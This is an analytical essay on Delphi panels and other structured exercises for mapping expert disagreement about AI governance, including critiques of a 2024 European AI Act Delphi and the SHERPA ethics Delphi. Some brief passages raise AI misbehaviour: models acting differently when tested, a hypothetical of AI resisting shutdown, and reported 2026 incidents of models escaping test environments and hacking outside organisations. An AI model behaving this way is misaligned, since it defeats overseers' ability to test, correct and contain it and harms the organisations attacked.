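# Delphi panels and other structured exercises for mapping expert disagreement about AI governance and AI risk

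## How a Delphi panel works and how it can map disagreement

Experts on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree widely about how dangerous it is. In a 2023 project that brought AI sceptics together with people worried about AI, the two groups' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity does not recover) differed by more than a factor of 100. Researchers have tried several structured exercises for recording such disagreements and the reasons behind them. The best known is the Delphi panel, a survey of experts in several rounds, in which each expert sees the others' anonymous answers and reasons and may revise their own answers.

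A simpler way to handle a spread of opinion is aggregation, which combines many people's probabilities into one number, such as a mean or a median. If five panellists put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and five put it at 10%, the mean is 5.05%. None of the ten believes that figure, and the mean would be the same if they had all said 5.05%. The median is also 5.05%, but one more sceptic would lower it to 0.1%, while one more worried panellist would instead raise it to 10%. A policymaker who has only the final figure can't tell why the two camps differ, or whether better evidence would bring them closer.

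### The procedure

The method began in the early 1950s as an Air Force study at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The experts in that study took the point of view of a Soviet planner, chose the best American industrial targets and estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a set amount (Linstone and Turoff, *The Delphi Method*, 1975). The alternative was a computer model almost too large for the machines of the day, and it would still have depended on guesses about Soviet policy. Delphi suits questions like this, where hard data are missing and any answer will depend on judgement.

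Norman Dalkey of RAND wrote in *Delphi* (Dalkey, 1967) that decision makers who want advice tend either to pick one adviser, for reasons ranging from friendship to reputation, or to convene a committee. Consulting a single adviser doesn't show how far equally competent people differ. In committees, dominant members take over, much of the talk is irrelevant, and everyone is under pressure to compromise. Each step of a Delphi is meant to address one or more of these faults.

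The organisers, whom the Delphi literature calls monitors, start by choosing a panel. There is no clear test for who belongs on it. RAND's researchers tried asking panellists to rate their own competence, and Dalkey reports no significant correlation between individuals' self-ratings and their accuracy, although subgroups of more confident panellists did slightly but consistently better than the whole panel. Linstone and Turoff reply that every committee has the same problem. That's fair, but Delphi reports often publish the percentage of panellists who hold each view, which committees rarely do, and those percentages depend heavily on who was invited.

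Next, every panellist fills in a questionnaire alone. In the versions relevant here, the panellist also writes a rationale, the reason for a rating or a forecast. Nobody learns who gave which answer. This anonymity guards against a dominant member. The studies Dalkey cites found that the person who talks most tends to sway the group, and that success in swaying it had no significant correlation with competence. Anonymity also makes it easier to do things people don't like doing openly, such as contradicting their superiors, backing down from a public position, or floating an idea that may turn out to be idiotic.

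The monitors then summarise the answers and send the summary to everyone. For a numerical question, they usually report the median and the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers. They ask anyone whose answer lies well outside that range to justify it. They circulate these justifications, then collect and circulate counter-arguments. Summarising spares the panel a lot of repetition, but it also gives the monitors a lot of power, because a bad summary can weaken or distort an argument before the panel sees it.

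After reading the summary, panellists answer again, still in private, so they can change their minds without losing face. They can also keep their original answers. The monitors report the group's view as a statistic, so they don't need a text that everyone can sign. Dalkey describes a spread of opinion in the final round as the normal outcome.

Monitors may fix the number of rounds in advance, stop once answers settle down, or stop when the panel reaches a consensus threshold, the share of answers that must fall close together before a study reports agreement. More rounds are not obviously better. In the summer of 1967, Dalkey divided ten graduate students into two groups of five and gave them twenty questions of the kind an almanac can answer. Each group answered half by anonymous questionnaire and half by structured discussion. Dalkey had expected discussion to produce more accurate answers,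 but the questionnaire answers were, if anything, slightly more accurate. Oddly, the questionnaire answers were better in the second round than in the fourth and last. Perhaps the students were tired, since they answered each set of questions in a single afternoon, or perhaps all the useful information had come out by round two and later changes were just random. An experiment with ten students and almanac questions can't settle how many rounds an AI panel needs, but it is a reason not to assume that an extra round would make the answers more accurate.

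Another early RAND experiment is more relevant to the AI studies. The researchers gave twenty almanac questions to 23 people who received the normal feedback and to a control group of 11 who were simply asked to think again. The control group saw no one else's answers and got no reminder of their own. On all but two questions the two groups converged by a similar amount, and the control group's second answers were just as accurate. Feedback did have some effect. The second-round range fell inside the first-round range on all twenty questions with feedback, but on only thirteen without it. Still, a good part of the movement seems to have come from people thinking again, so convergence in a Delphi study doesn't by itself show that the experts persuaded one another.

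Linstone and Turoff warn that a panel can also converge artificially, because dissenters get discouraged and drop out if the monitors don't explore a disagreement.

### Turoff's policy Delphi

Murray Turoff introduced the policy Delphi, a version of the method that does not aim for agreement, in 1969 and described it in print in 1970. Its monitors try to bring out the strongest opposing positions on a policy question and the reasons for each. In a later chapter on the method, Turoff defends this approach by arguing that on policy questions "there are no experts, only informed advocates and referees". For example, an engineer can estimate how much a safety test would cost, but is only one advocate among several on whether governments should require it.

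A Delphi meant to find every serious position needs a mixed panel, because a homogeneous group will miss some positions and dwell on the issues its members happen to care about. Early Delphis mostly used homogeneous groups of specialists, which makes sense if the aim is a good estimate of a technical quantity. Turoff wanted a panel of ten to fifty people that included each side of the issue, plus a couple of devil's advocates as a general rule. He also wanted at least two monitors, so that they could check each other.

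Turoff's panellists rate policy options on two scales and the arguments about those options on two others, rather than voting for or against a proposal.

| Scale | What panellists rate | Top of the scale | Bottom of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desirability | A policy option | Very desirable: justifiable on its own merit | Very undesirable: extremely harmful |
| Feasibility | A policy option | Definitely feasible: no further research needed, no political roadblocks | Definitely unfeasible: unworkable |
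| Importance | An argument | Very important: bears directly on the major issues | Unimportant: no relevance |
| Confidence | An argument | Certain: low risk of being wrong | Unreliable: no use as a basis for a decision |

Asking about desirability and feasibility separately helps distinguish panellists who oppose an idea from those who doubt it will happen. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, ran a policy Delphi on European AI rules and found that their experts considered greater citizen participation desirable but less probable. On a single scale of support, some of those experts might have given the idea a low rating because of their doubts, and their answers would have looked the same as those of opponents. Turoff noticed that items rated high on one scale and low on the other tend to start the best arguments, and sometimes lead panellists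 to propose new options.

A panellist's rating of a claim's importance may also differ from their confidence that it is true. For example, a panellist may think it's false that strict licensing would drive AI companies abroad, but still rate the claim very important because ministers believe it and will act on it. Another may be certain that the claim is true and think it hardly matters.

Each scale has four points and no midpoint, because in Turoff's view a neutral answer carries little information in a policy debate. Panellists can always answer "no judgment", but someone who sees good reasons on both sides has to pick a side or be left out of the count.

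A full exercise has six phases. The monitors formulate the issues, lay out the options and collect initial positions. They then gather the reasons for any disagreement, have the panel evaluate those reasons, and ask it to reconsider the options. Doing this properly takes about five rounds. Most monitors shorten it to three or four by drafting the obvious issues themselves, supplying an initial list of options, and asking for positions and underlying assumptions together in round one. This favours the monitors' own ideas, because anything a panellist adds later gets less scrutiny.

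One reason not to cut too many rounds is that a panel that stops after two may end before its members start to argue carefully. Turoff describes panellists with strong views who see the opposing votes in round two, assume that the other side hasn't understood the problem, and write a few simple comments to explain it. They start to argue carefully only in round three, when they see that the other side still thinks it has a point.

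All this produces a lot of paper. In a 1970 policy Delphi on American civil defence, panellists received some seventy items in the first round and wrote about eight times as much material in return. To find the real splits in a pile like that, the planning researcher Jerry Schneider suggested a simple index, which Turoff passes on. Divide the panel into subgroups, take each subgroup's average rating of an item, and add up the absolute differences between every pair:

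P = Σ |mᵢ − mⱼ|, summed over all pairs of subgroups i and j

Suppose civil servants average 1.5 on an AI licensing proposal, academics 2.0 and company staff 3.5. The differences between each pair of groups are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.0, which add up to a P of 4.0. If all three averages were 2.5, P would be zero. Sorting items by P shows which ones divide the affiliations most. But P doesn't measure disagreement within a subgroup. If half the academics strongly support a proposal and half strongly oppose it, their average falls in the middle and P may be tiny.

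A policy Delphi produces a set of options, the main arguments for and against each, and the panel's ratings of the options and arguments. Turoff intended a decision maker or small committee to use these results to make the decision. The panel can still end in agreement, and an honest monitor can't rule that out. It can also start in agreement and end in disagreement, when panellists find the issue harder than they had thought.

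In an argumentative Delphi, the panel mainly evaluates the arguments themselves, whereas a policy Delphi panel judges options and uses arguments to explain its ratings. The difference is mostly one of emphasis, and PH Gmünd's *Delphi variants*, a short guide from a German university of education, lists both as forms that don't aim at consensus. Kuusi (1999), in *Expertise in the Future Use of Generic Technologies*, proposed the name "Argument Delphi" after running three technology panels, on household information services, biotechnology and materials.

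In one online version of the Delphi, each statement about the future comes with two or three starter arguments. Panellists give an estimate and must support it by choosing an argument from the list or adding a new one. The software ranks the arguments by how many people have chosen them, so a panel of hundreds can exchange reasons without the monitors having to edit thousands of comments. The ranking brings back a little of the group pressure that anonymity was meant to remove, because arguments that are popular early on appear at the top of the list for everyone who comes later.

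### Where the disagreement comes from

Turoff thought the success of a policy Delphi would probably depend on whether the monitors could distinguish disagreements caused by missing information about an option's effects from those caused by panellists' conflicting interests. For AI, it helps to divide the causes a little more finely.

Some disagreements arise because panellists understand a term differently. One panellist answers a question about "AI catastrophe" with human extinction in mind, while another is thinking of a cyberattack that costs $100 billion. Their probabilities may differ by a factor of a hundred even if they expect the same future. This is the easiest kind of disagreement to fix, because the monitors only have to define the term, and it is embarrassing to discover after publication. Turoff found that votes on policy items were very sensitive to wording, and advised monitors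 to let panellists suggest changes, which then go into the next round as new items.

Others are about facts, meaning things that are already true or false, such as whether current AI models behave better when they can tell that someone is testing them. Experiments can provide evidence on that question, so if one panellist knows of a relevant experiment and another doesn't, a round of feedback may be enough to resolve their disagreement.

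Disagreements about forecasts are harder to settle, since nobody can look up the answer. Two people could agree on everything current models can do and still disagree about whether AI systems will run whole research laboratories without human staff by 2040. They can compare their reasons now, but will have to wait to find out who was right.

Panellists can also disagree about values. Two of them might agree that delaying a new AI model by a year would cut the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point and hold up some medical discoveries for that year, yet only one would accept the delay. Another round of evidence won't resolve their disagreement, because they already agree on the facts and forecasts.

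Turoff's scales offer a rough way to tell these disagreements apart. If two panellists give the same argument opposite confidence ratings, they probably disagree about a fact or a forecast. If both call the argument certain but split over whether the policy is desirable, they more likely disagree about values. But as Turoff admitted, people aren't always fully aware of what motivates their views. Someone who dislikes regulation, for example, may well find the evidence against it unusually convincing.

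Other exercises look more directly for the causes of disagreement. A persuasion tournament is a forecasting contest that rewards participants for persuasive reasons as well as for accuracy. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, and what evidence would change each side's view. Much of that work is a search for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would probably change someone's view on a larger question. If a sceptic would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 5% on learning that AI systems had begun to resist being switched off, then whether AI systems will do so is a crux for that sceptic. It may not be a crux for a worried colleague who already assumes they will.

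## A policy Delphi on the future of European AI rules

Ojanen and colleagues believe that theirs is the first policy Delphi on the governance of AI itself. Earlier Delphis mostly covered how AI would develop in one sector, such as healthcare or education, or ethical principles in general terms. The four researchers, all at the Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki, questioned European experts in the spring of 2024 and published the results in December 2025. Many of their questions concern the European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. The researchers wanted to know what would make the law "future-proof", or able to keep working as the technology changed. The EU published the final text in July 2024, less than a month after the survey closed, so the panellists were judging a law that nobody had yet enforced.

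### The panel and the questionnaires

The researchers tested their questions at an expert roundtable in Brussels in October 2023. In April 2024 they emailed invitations to 203 people in universities, think tanks, companies, the European Commission and the European Parliament. Twenty-two people answered the first questionnaire and 19 answered the second. In total, 29 people answered at least one, about one in seven of those invited.

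Round one drew eight academics, seven people from think tanks and other non-profits, five policymakers and two people from industry. Round two drew six, seven, five and one from the same groups, respectively. A panel of 29 is a normal size for a policy Delphi, but only three panellists came from industry and none of them answered both rounds, which is a problem in a study about regulating companies.

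The first questionnaire had 18 items. Eight were statements about the future, which panellists rated for probability and desirability on five-point scales. In others, panellists ranked a list of issues. The second questionnaire had 12 items, mostly about how important certain policies were or whether the EU should pursue them. The researchers dropped the ranking items because panellists had found them hard to answer. Nearly every question had a text box for a rationale.

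Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge departing from standard Delphi practice in two ways. Their second questionnaire mentioned some general findings from round one instead of reporting the results back, and it asked new questions, so nobody revised their earlier answers. They also sent it to the whole original mailing list, and seven of the 19 people who answered had not taken part in round one.

Unlike Turoff's scales, theirs also have a neutral middle answer, which has a large effect on what the study reports as consensus.

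### What the panel expected and what it wanted

The panel's clearest forecast was that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up. In round one, 81% thought this likely or very likely, nobody thought it unlikely, and 86% called it undesirable or very undesirable. The same share wanted robust treaties or international bodies for governing AI by the end of the decade, but only six of the 22 panellists thought these were likely.

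In round two, 80% disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on industry self-regulation, and 10% agreed. One panellist argued that competition makes self-regulation unworkable, and said that AI companies in the UK had promised early access to their models for testing and then hadn't provided it. The lack of industry panellists probably inflates the 80%, but not by enough to change the majority view. If four more company staff had answered, matching the number of policymakers, and all four had backed self-regulation, about two thirds of the panel would still have rejected it.

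The panel was less united on computing power. Of the panellists, 58% agreed that the EU should regulate the infrastructure, computing power and chips needed to develop AI, and not just the uses of AI, while 21% disagreed. Ojanen and colleagues report no consensus because their lowest threshold is 60%. They also point out that such rules could quickly become obsolete if models came to need less computing power.

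The study's main finding is what the researchers call a desirability-probability gap. The table gives the panel's average ratings of all eight statements about the future, from 1 (very undesirable or very unlikely) to 5 (very desirable or very likely).

| Statement | Desirability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Robust global AI governance exists by the end of the decade | 4.38 | 2.91 |
| The EU sets up new ways for citizens to take part in AI governance | 4.14 | 2.82 |
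| Public infrastructure and open-source systems become central to the EU's approach | 3.95 | 3.09 |
| The European AI Office becomes a powerful, well-resourced enforcer within five years | 3.91 | 3.23 |
| The AI Act's risk-based approach proves future-proof | 3.70 | 3.10 |
| Safety concerns lead to severe restrictions on ever larger models in the next few years | 3.33 | 2.68 |
| EU regulation hinders innovation and drives companies and talent abroad | 1.86 | 2.64 |
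| AI develops too fast for governments over the next ten years | 1.67 | 4.18 |

The panel rated each of the first six statements as more desirable than probable, and each of the last two as more probable than desirable, so every gap is discouraging. But Ojanen and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the experts viewed citizen participation and global governance as "most improbable". The average probability ratings for both are just under 3, the neutral point, and the ratings for all six welcome developments are similar, between 2.68 and 3.23. The gap is widest for global governance and citizen participation mainly because the panel rated those two as most desirable.

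The wording may have raised the desirability score. "Robust" global governance is hard to object to when the statement doesn't mention what it would cost or which national powers it would replace. A version that included those details might well have scored lower on desirability, which would have narrowed the gap.

Ojanen and colleagues asked only for probability, although they often write as if the answers also measured feasibility. A panellist who thinks citizen panels would be easy to set up but doesn't expect Brussels to do it would choose "unlikely", and so would one who thinks such panels would never work. A policymaker would want to know which of the two had answered, because the idea needs political support in the first case and a better design in the second.

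The researchers offer several explanations for the gap. One is that laws take years to write while the technology keeps moving. The AI Act took several years to draft, and one panellist remarked that many people still thought it rushed. Another is that governments that believe they are in an AI race may rule out policies that look like a way of losing it. A third is that politicians have little reason to accept drawbacks now for benefits that arrive after the next election. These explanations are plausible, but the panel never rated them, so they are only the researchers' interpretation.

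### Enforcement and legal drafting

In round two, 18 panellists rated how important six factors were for keeping European AI rules future-proof. A rating of "very important" was worth five points, so a factor could score at most 90.

| Factor | Score |
|---|---|
| Enough resources for the AI Office and national authorities | 80 |
| Updating the rules through secondary legislation | 71 |
| A technology-neutral definition of AI systems | 65 |
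| The risk-based approach | 65 |
| Developing technical standards with industry | 64 |
| National sandboxes, where companies can test products under supervision | 61 |

Ojanen and colleagues conclude from these scores and the comments that the future of the law depends more on enforcement than on its scope or technical details. This challenges the EU's approach, which relies heavily on sandboxes and on technology neutrality, the principle that a law should regulate what technologies do without singling out particular ones. Several panellists supported this conclusion by criticising the Commission's weak enforcement of the EU's data protection law.

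Panellists could easily agree, though, that an authority should have enough resources, and they didn't have to give up anything else on the list to say so. Some may also have had a stake in the answer. The researchers invited staff in the Commission department that houses the AI Office, and five of the 19 second-round panellists were policymakers from the Commission or the Parliament.

The score of 65 for technology neutrality reflects a split panel rather than lukewarm support. Six panellists called a technology-neutral definition very important, and four called it unimportant to some degree. One academic wrote that technology-neutral regulation was desirable but that a technology-neutral definition of AI might be a "red herring". Anyone who shared that view would have given the definition a low score while still supporting technology-neutral regulation, so low scores here are only weak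 evidence of opposition to such regulation.

### When neutral answers count as consensus

Ojanen and colleagues took their consensus thresholds from an earlier policy Delphi in health research. Consensus is high if more than 80% of the answers fall into a combined category, medium if more than 70% do, and low if more than 60% do. Their example of a combined category is "a 1 or a 2", two answers on the same side of the scale, but in practice they combined whichever neighbouring answers were most common, even if one of them was neutral.

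Combining neutral answers with those on one side can overstate agreement, as it did for the statement about severe restrictions on large models. Of the 22 panellists, one thought such restrictions very unlikely, nine thought them unlikely, nine were neutral, two thought them likely and one very likely. Adding the 41% who chose "unlikely" to the 41% who were neutral gives 82%, and the study reports a high consensus of "neutral to unlikely". But only ten panellists, or 45%, were on the unlikely side. If the researchers had combined only answers on the same side, the statement wouldn't have reached even their lowest threshold.

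Grouping the answers by side gives a different picture of several results.

| Item | Unlikely or disagree | Neutral | Likely or agree | Reported consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe restrictions on large models | 45% | 41% | 14% | High |
| Global governance by the end of the decade | 36% | 36% | 27% | Low |
| The AI Act's approach proves future-proof | 24% | 43% | 33% | Low |
| EU regulation drives innovation abroad | 45% | 36% | 18% | Low |
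| The EU should regulate computing power | 21% | 21% | 58% | None |
| The EU should rely on self-regulation | 80% | 10% | 10% | High |

Regulating computing power is the only one of the six items reported as having no consensus, although the panel leaned more clearly towards it than towards any of the four forecasts above it. One more panellist in favour would have moved it to "low" consensus.

The result for global governance is even stranger. The study reports a low consensus of "neutral to unlikely", at 68%, but "neutral" and "likely" together make up 59%. If one panellist had answered "likely" instead of "very likely", that figure would have been 64%, and the answers would have shown a consensus in both directions.

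A neutral answer can mean that the panellist thinks the odds are even, has no idea, or finds the statement too vague to judge, but none of these means "somewhat unlikely". Ojanen and colleagues come close to admitting the problem when they write that the panel showed more consensus "or at least neutrality" than they had expected. They publish the full spread of answers for most items, so readers can redo the count. The result on self-regulation clearly holds after a recount. It should strictly count as medium consensus, because it is exactly 80% and the higher category requires more than 80%, but the panel was clearly not split.

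### What the comments add to the scores

Panellists gave similar ratings when asked how serious the risks from AI would be over the next two decades, with an average of 3.95 out of 5. Their comments showed that some were thinking of near-term and medium-term harms to society, while others were concerned about long-term threats to human existence. Two panellists who both chose "significant" could therefore have been rating different risks.

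The two camps would have regulators spend their time differently. One panellist thought the safety perspective insufficient on its own and saw concentrated power as the major risk. Another called talk of safety partly reductive, but thought it could make international cooperation possible. The second questionnaire asked whether such cooperation should focus mainly on the safety of the most advanced systems, and the panel was divided, with an average of 2.68. Ojanen and colleagues don't report how many people belonged to each camp, or whether the panel split along the same lines on this question.

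Several panellists stressed the importance of citizen participation in their comments, yet the panel ranked it last among five aspects of AI governance. The researchers suggest that experts like the idea of democratic input but put technical measures first when forced to choose. Consistent with this reading, one panellist wrote that participation was important, but that it was even more important to define the governance mechanisms that citizens' views could feed into.

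Citizen participation came last by a small margin, so its position is not firm. The researchers added up each item's ranks across 21 panellists, so a lower total meant a higher priority. Transparency and fairness came first with 59, two items tied on 63, antitrust and open-source policy had 64, and citizen participation had 66. If the panellists had ranked the five items at random, each item's expected total would have been 63, and all five totals were within four points of that.

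Participation ranked higher in another round-one question, where panellists chose the three most important gaps in the EU's approach to AI regulation from a list of ten and ranked them. The lack of instruments for citizen participation came second, just behind the concentration of power in large American companies. It seems that the panel valued participation quite highly and that its rank depended on what else was on the list.

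The comments also show that one question was badly built. Panellists rated the importance of a new international scientific body, and the questionnaire gave two examples: an AI version of the UN panel that reviews climate science, and an AI version of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The first would assess other people's research and the second would presumably do its own. The ratings were more spread out than for any other item in round two. Linstone and Turoff's handbook includes a warning against compound statements, because nobody can tell which half a panellist was voting on. Elsewhere in the questionnaire, one academic asked for a CERN for AI with €100 billion over ten years, arguing that Europe's current investments were too small and fragmented. Another wanted Europe to abandon the race mentality and ask first what its societies need.

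### Is it still a Delphi if nobody replies?

The panellists wrote down their reasons for the researchers, but never saw or rated one another's. The researchers sorted the reasons into themes and quoted some, but considered the comments too numerous to reproduce in the article. Readers therefore learn that certain arguments exist, but can't tell how many panellists accept them or how opponents would reply.

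Commenting on the forecast that AI will outpace governments, one policymaker wrote that AI is spreading faster than anyone can understand its effects, and that democracies are slow because they have to consult every group in society. An academic called the forecast an old argument that is not always true, since the purpose of regulation is to set out the values that new technologies must fit. Neither had seen the other's comment, but both answered the second questionnaire, so the researchers could have sent each the other's argument and asked for a response. They might have learned whether the two disagreed about how fast AI was spreading, or only about what regulation is for.

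Ojanen and colleagues defend their design on several grounds. Round one produced too much material to send back in full. They intended round two to explore specific policies in more depth, and a policy Delphi is supposed to reveal a wide range of options without pushing people towards a group view. Adding new panellists widened that range. Newcomers couldn't have meaningfully refined first-round answers, and the researchers saw no systematic difference between newcomers' ratings and those of returning panellists.

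The defence works well enough if the aim is to collect options. Seven extra people probably did bring extra ideas, and group pressure can't explain the panel's agreement, because the panellists hardly formed a group. The 81% who expect governments to fall behind each reached that view separately, which can't be said of the final round in many ordinary Delphis.

The study works less well for mapping disagreement. Summarising comments is the monitors' job, and the volume of comments was a reason to do it. The researchers could also have shown newcomers a page of opposing arguments and asked them to rate each one, without asking them to revise anything. The study is closer to two linked surveys with good comment boxes than to a Delphi in the usual sense. It records positions and some of the reasons for them, but it can't show which reasons would hold up once the other side had replied.

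### What has happened since

Most of the forecasts aren't due yet. The one about AI outpacing governments runs to 2034, and the one about a powerful AI Office to 2029. By December 2026, though, a good deal of evidence was available on the panel's claim about enforcement.

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and seek fines of up to 3% of a company's global turnover. A few days earlier, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible had 36 staff. That same month, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained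 that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese business news report. The same report, citing the Parliament's think tank, says that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which national body would be their contact point for supervision, although the deadline was August 2025.

All this supports the panel's concern about resources. The AI Office has since become more active. Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was already expanding the office as enforcement began, and on 24 August the office sent AI companies its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its reach is still limited, because companies generally have until August 2027 to make older models comply (the law firm Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

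Other events suggest that the panel underrated the importance of the law's wording. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. If it doesn't, more inspectors won't close that gap.

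Technical standards, which the panel placed fifth of the six factors, are another example. The European standards bodies then missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards needed for high-risk AI systems, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The EU cited the delay as one of its reasons for amending the law.

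The amendment is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). It postpones the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate. It also bans tools that create fake nude images of people. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) thinks the changes mostly gave Brussels more time. She complains that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment didn't fix this. The panel had few industry members, so it may have underrepresented this view.

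Ojanen and colleagues had warned that the Digital Omnibus might strip authorities of tools they needed to make the AI Act future-proof, but the proposal they cite is a companion bill that amends data protection and other digital laws, not the AI Act. Two months later, Ojanen, Björk and colleagues (2026) were more hopeful about the bill that does amend the Act. Their policy brief, *Framework for Democratic AI Governance*, recommended using it to centralise enforcement in the AI Office. So far the warning looks half right. The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule, but authorities cannot enforce the postponed rules on high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

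In their article, the researchers also say that the forecast about large models has proved correct, since governments have not restricted them on safety grounds, but fewer than half of the panel had made that forecast. The EU now has a legal route to such restrictions. Stan (2026) reported in August, in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, that the Commission can limit a model's access to the market.

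The EU has also kept one instrument that the panel rejected. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Companies that don't sign have to show in another way that they comply, and since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to act against those that break the underlying rules. The 2024 questionnaire grouped codes of practice with standards and conformity assessments under self-regulation and had no question about a code backed by fines, so some of the 80% might well accept the present arrangement.

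## Panels on AI ethics and on the governance of general AI

Most Delphi studies of AI have examined how a particular field will use it. Ojanen and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Alon and colleagues in *Futures* on the shortage of panels about governance. Radiologists can draw on daily experience to estimate how soon software will read scans, but nobody has comparable experience of a treaty on AI. The results of a governance panel therefore depend more on who sits on it and what the monitors ask.

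Two Delphi studies that covered rules for AI seem to contradict each other. In a European study on AI ethics and human rights, panellists rated regulation lower than any other kind of remedy. In a worldwide study on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could handle unfamiliar problems at least about as well as people do, most panellists gave top ratings to several strict rules. The AGI panel's views seem closer to those of the 2024 European panel, which rejected self-regulation.

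### Three rounds on ethics and human rights

The ethics Delphi was part of SHERPA, an EU-funded research project on AI and big data. *Delphi Study Report* (Santiago, Stahl and colleagues, 2020) presents the results, and *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence* (Stahl, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) later reported them in a journal article. The team invited 231 experts, most of them European, found through the project's stakeholder board, mailing list and partners' contacts. It received 41 usable sets of answers in round one, 26 in round two and 43 in round three. The last answers came in October 2020, the year before the European Commission proposed the AI Act.

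Round one consisted of five open questions about ethical problems, existing remedies and better ones. Panellists mentioned lack of transparency 19 times, privacy and discrimination 17 times each, and the loss of human decision-making 12 times. They mentioned physical harm only once, which the researchers found notable given self-driving cars and autonomous weapons.

For round two, the researchers drew up a list of 39 issues and 52 remedies, partly from these answers and partly from SHERPA's other work. Panellists scored each issue from 1 to 5 for its reach, its significance and the attention it was likely to get. They scored each remedy for desirability, feasibility and probability. The full round required 273 ratings, and not everyone finished. An average of 25 people rated each issue, but only 19 rated each remedy in the last group.

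Misuse of personal data had the highest average score across attention, reach and significance (4.05), followed by lack of privacy (3.96) and lack of access to information (3.85). The "awakening" of AI averaged 3.01. It ranked fourth for attention but in the bottom five for both reach and significance, so the panel expected people to talk about it a lot but didn't think it mattered much. Averaging the three scores is an odd way to find priorities, because it lowers the scores of neglected issues.

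The researchers sorted the remedies into three groups. Regulatory measures needed action by a government body, technical measures came from industry, and "other" covered everything else, such as journalism and company ethics boards.

| Kind of remedy | Number on the list | Desirability | Feasibility | Probability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory | 18 | 3.70 | 3.31 | 2.79 | 3.26 |
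| Technical | 8 | 4.34 | 3.56 | 3.29 | 3.73 |
| Other | 26 | 4.12 | 3.85 | 3.49 | 3.82 |

The 15 remedies with the best overall scores went forward to round three, where each panellist picked up to three for immediate action. Methods for testing AI systems got the most votes, chosen by 16 of the 43 panellists. Frameworks and toolkits for managing projects got 13 votes, and stakeholder dialogue got 10. Stahl and colleagues had hoped for agreement but report that they didn't find it. They don't name a consensus threshold, but the top remedy's 37% support would fall below any reasonable one.

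The panellists who chose testing didn't agree on who should do it either. Their suggestions included "global experts", "Europe" and "industries". Many other panellists gave no reason for their choice, including all five who picked high-level expert groups.

### How regulation fell off the list

In round one, when panellists could propose anything, regulation was the most common proposal, with 13 mentions against 11 for education campaigns. In round two, none of the 18 regulatory measures ranked in the top 15, and 12 ranked in the bottom 15. Stahl and colleagues conclude that their experts saw none of the AI laws then under debate as a priority, but the round-three shortlist didn't include any of those laws for the experts to choose.

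SHERPA's researchers asked about desirability and feasibility separately, as Turoff did, but then averaged the ratings into an overall score, which is a large part of the problem. Regulation trailed the "other" remedies by 0.42 points on desirability, 0.54 on feasibility and 0.70 on probability, so about three quarters of its overall deficit came from feasibility and probability rather than desirability.

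Averaging also favours measures that already exist, since they are clearly feasible and probable. Four regulatory measures, including a binding international convention and better enforcement of human rights law, scored at least 4 for desirability but missed the shortlist. Ethical codes, high-level expert groups and open letters made the shortlist even though each scored below 4 for desirability.

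Stahl and colleagues noticed that vague proposals also did well. It's hard to object to "exchange of best practices" (4.43 overall), whereas the regulatory list included specific ideas such as an EU register of advanced robots (2.85). Citizens' juries, which one panellist had proposed in round one, scored 2.82, the third-lowest of all 52 remedies. Santiago and colleagues had suggested that such juries could encourage dialogue among stakeholders, and stakeholder dialogue came third in the final vote. The panel may have liked the aim but disliked juries as a way to achieve it, or some panellists may have been unsure what a citizens' jury would do.

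The questionnaire had a comment box after the regulatory measures, but nobody wrote in it. The other three sections of round two drew seven comments in total.

The exchange of reasons may have led panellists who had proposed laws to change their minds. Before round two, the researchers sent the panel a link to a 14-page summary of round one. It included arguments for regulation, such as that it can be enforced, and against it, such as that technology moves faster than the people writing the rules. Many supporters of regulation may instead have skipped round two. The researchers can't tell which happened, because the university's ethics approval required anonymous answers and they couldn't link one person's replies across rounds.

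Stahl and colleagues explain the lack of agreement differently. They think "AI" covers too many technologies to be a useful starting point, and that its problems and remedies are too entangled to rank one by one. This may well explain why the final votes were so scattered, but not why regulation went from first place to last, since the experts were discussing the same broad idea of AI throughout.

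The exact order of the remedies means little. Stahl and colleagues put the margin of error on the round-two scores at 0.14 to 0.2 and acknowledge that many items are closer together than that. Even that margin looks too low, since 20 raters whose scores typically lie about a point from the average would give a margin nearer 0.5.

Neither write-up breaks the respondents down by profession or country, but SHERPA posted the raw answers online, so readers can check how widely the panellists' answers varied. On regulation, the project didn't follow its panel and instead drew on its other research to recommend stronger EU rules and an EU agency for AI.

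### Twenty-two questions about AGI

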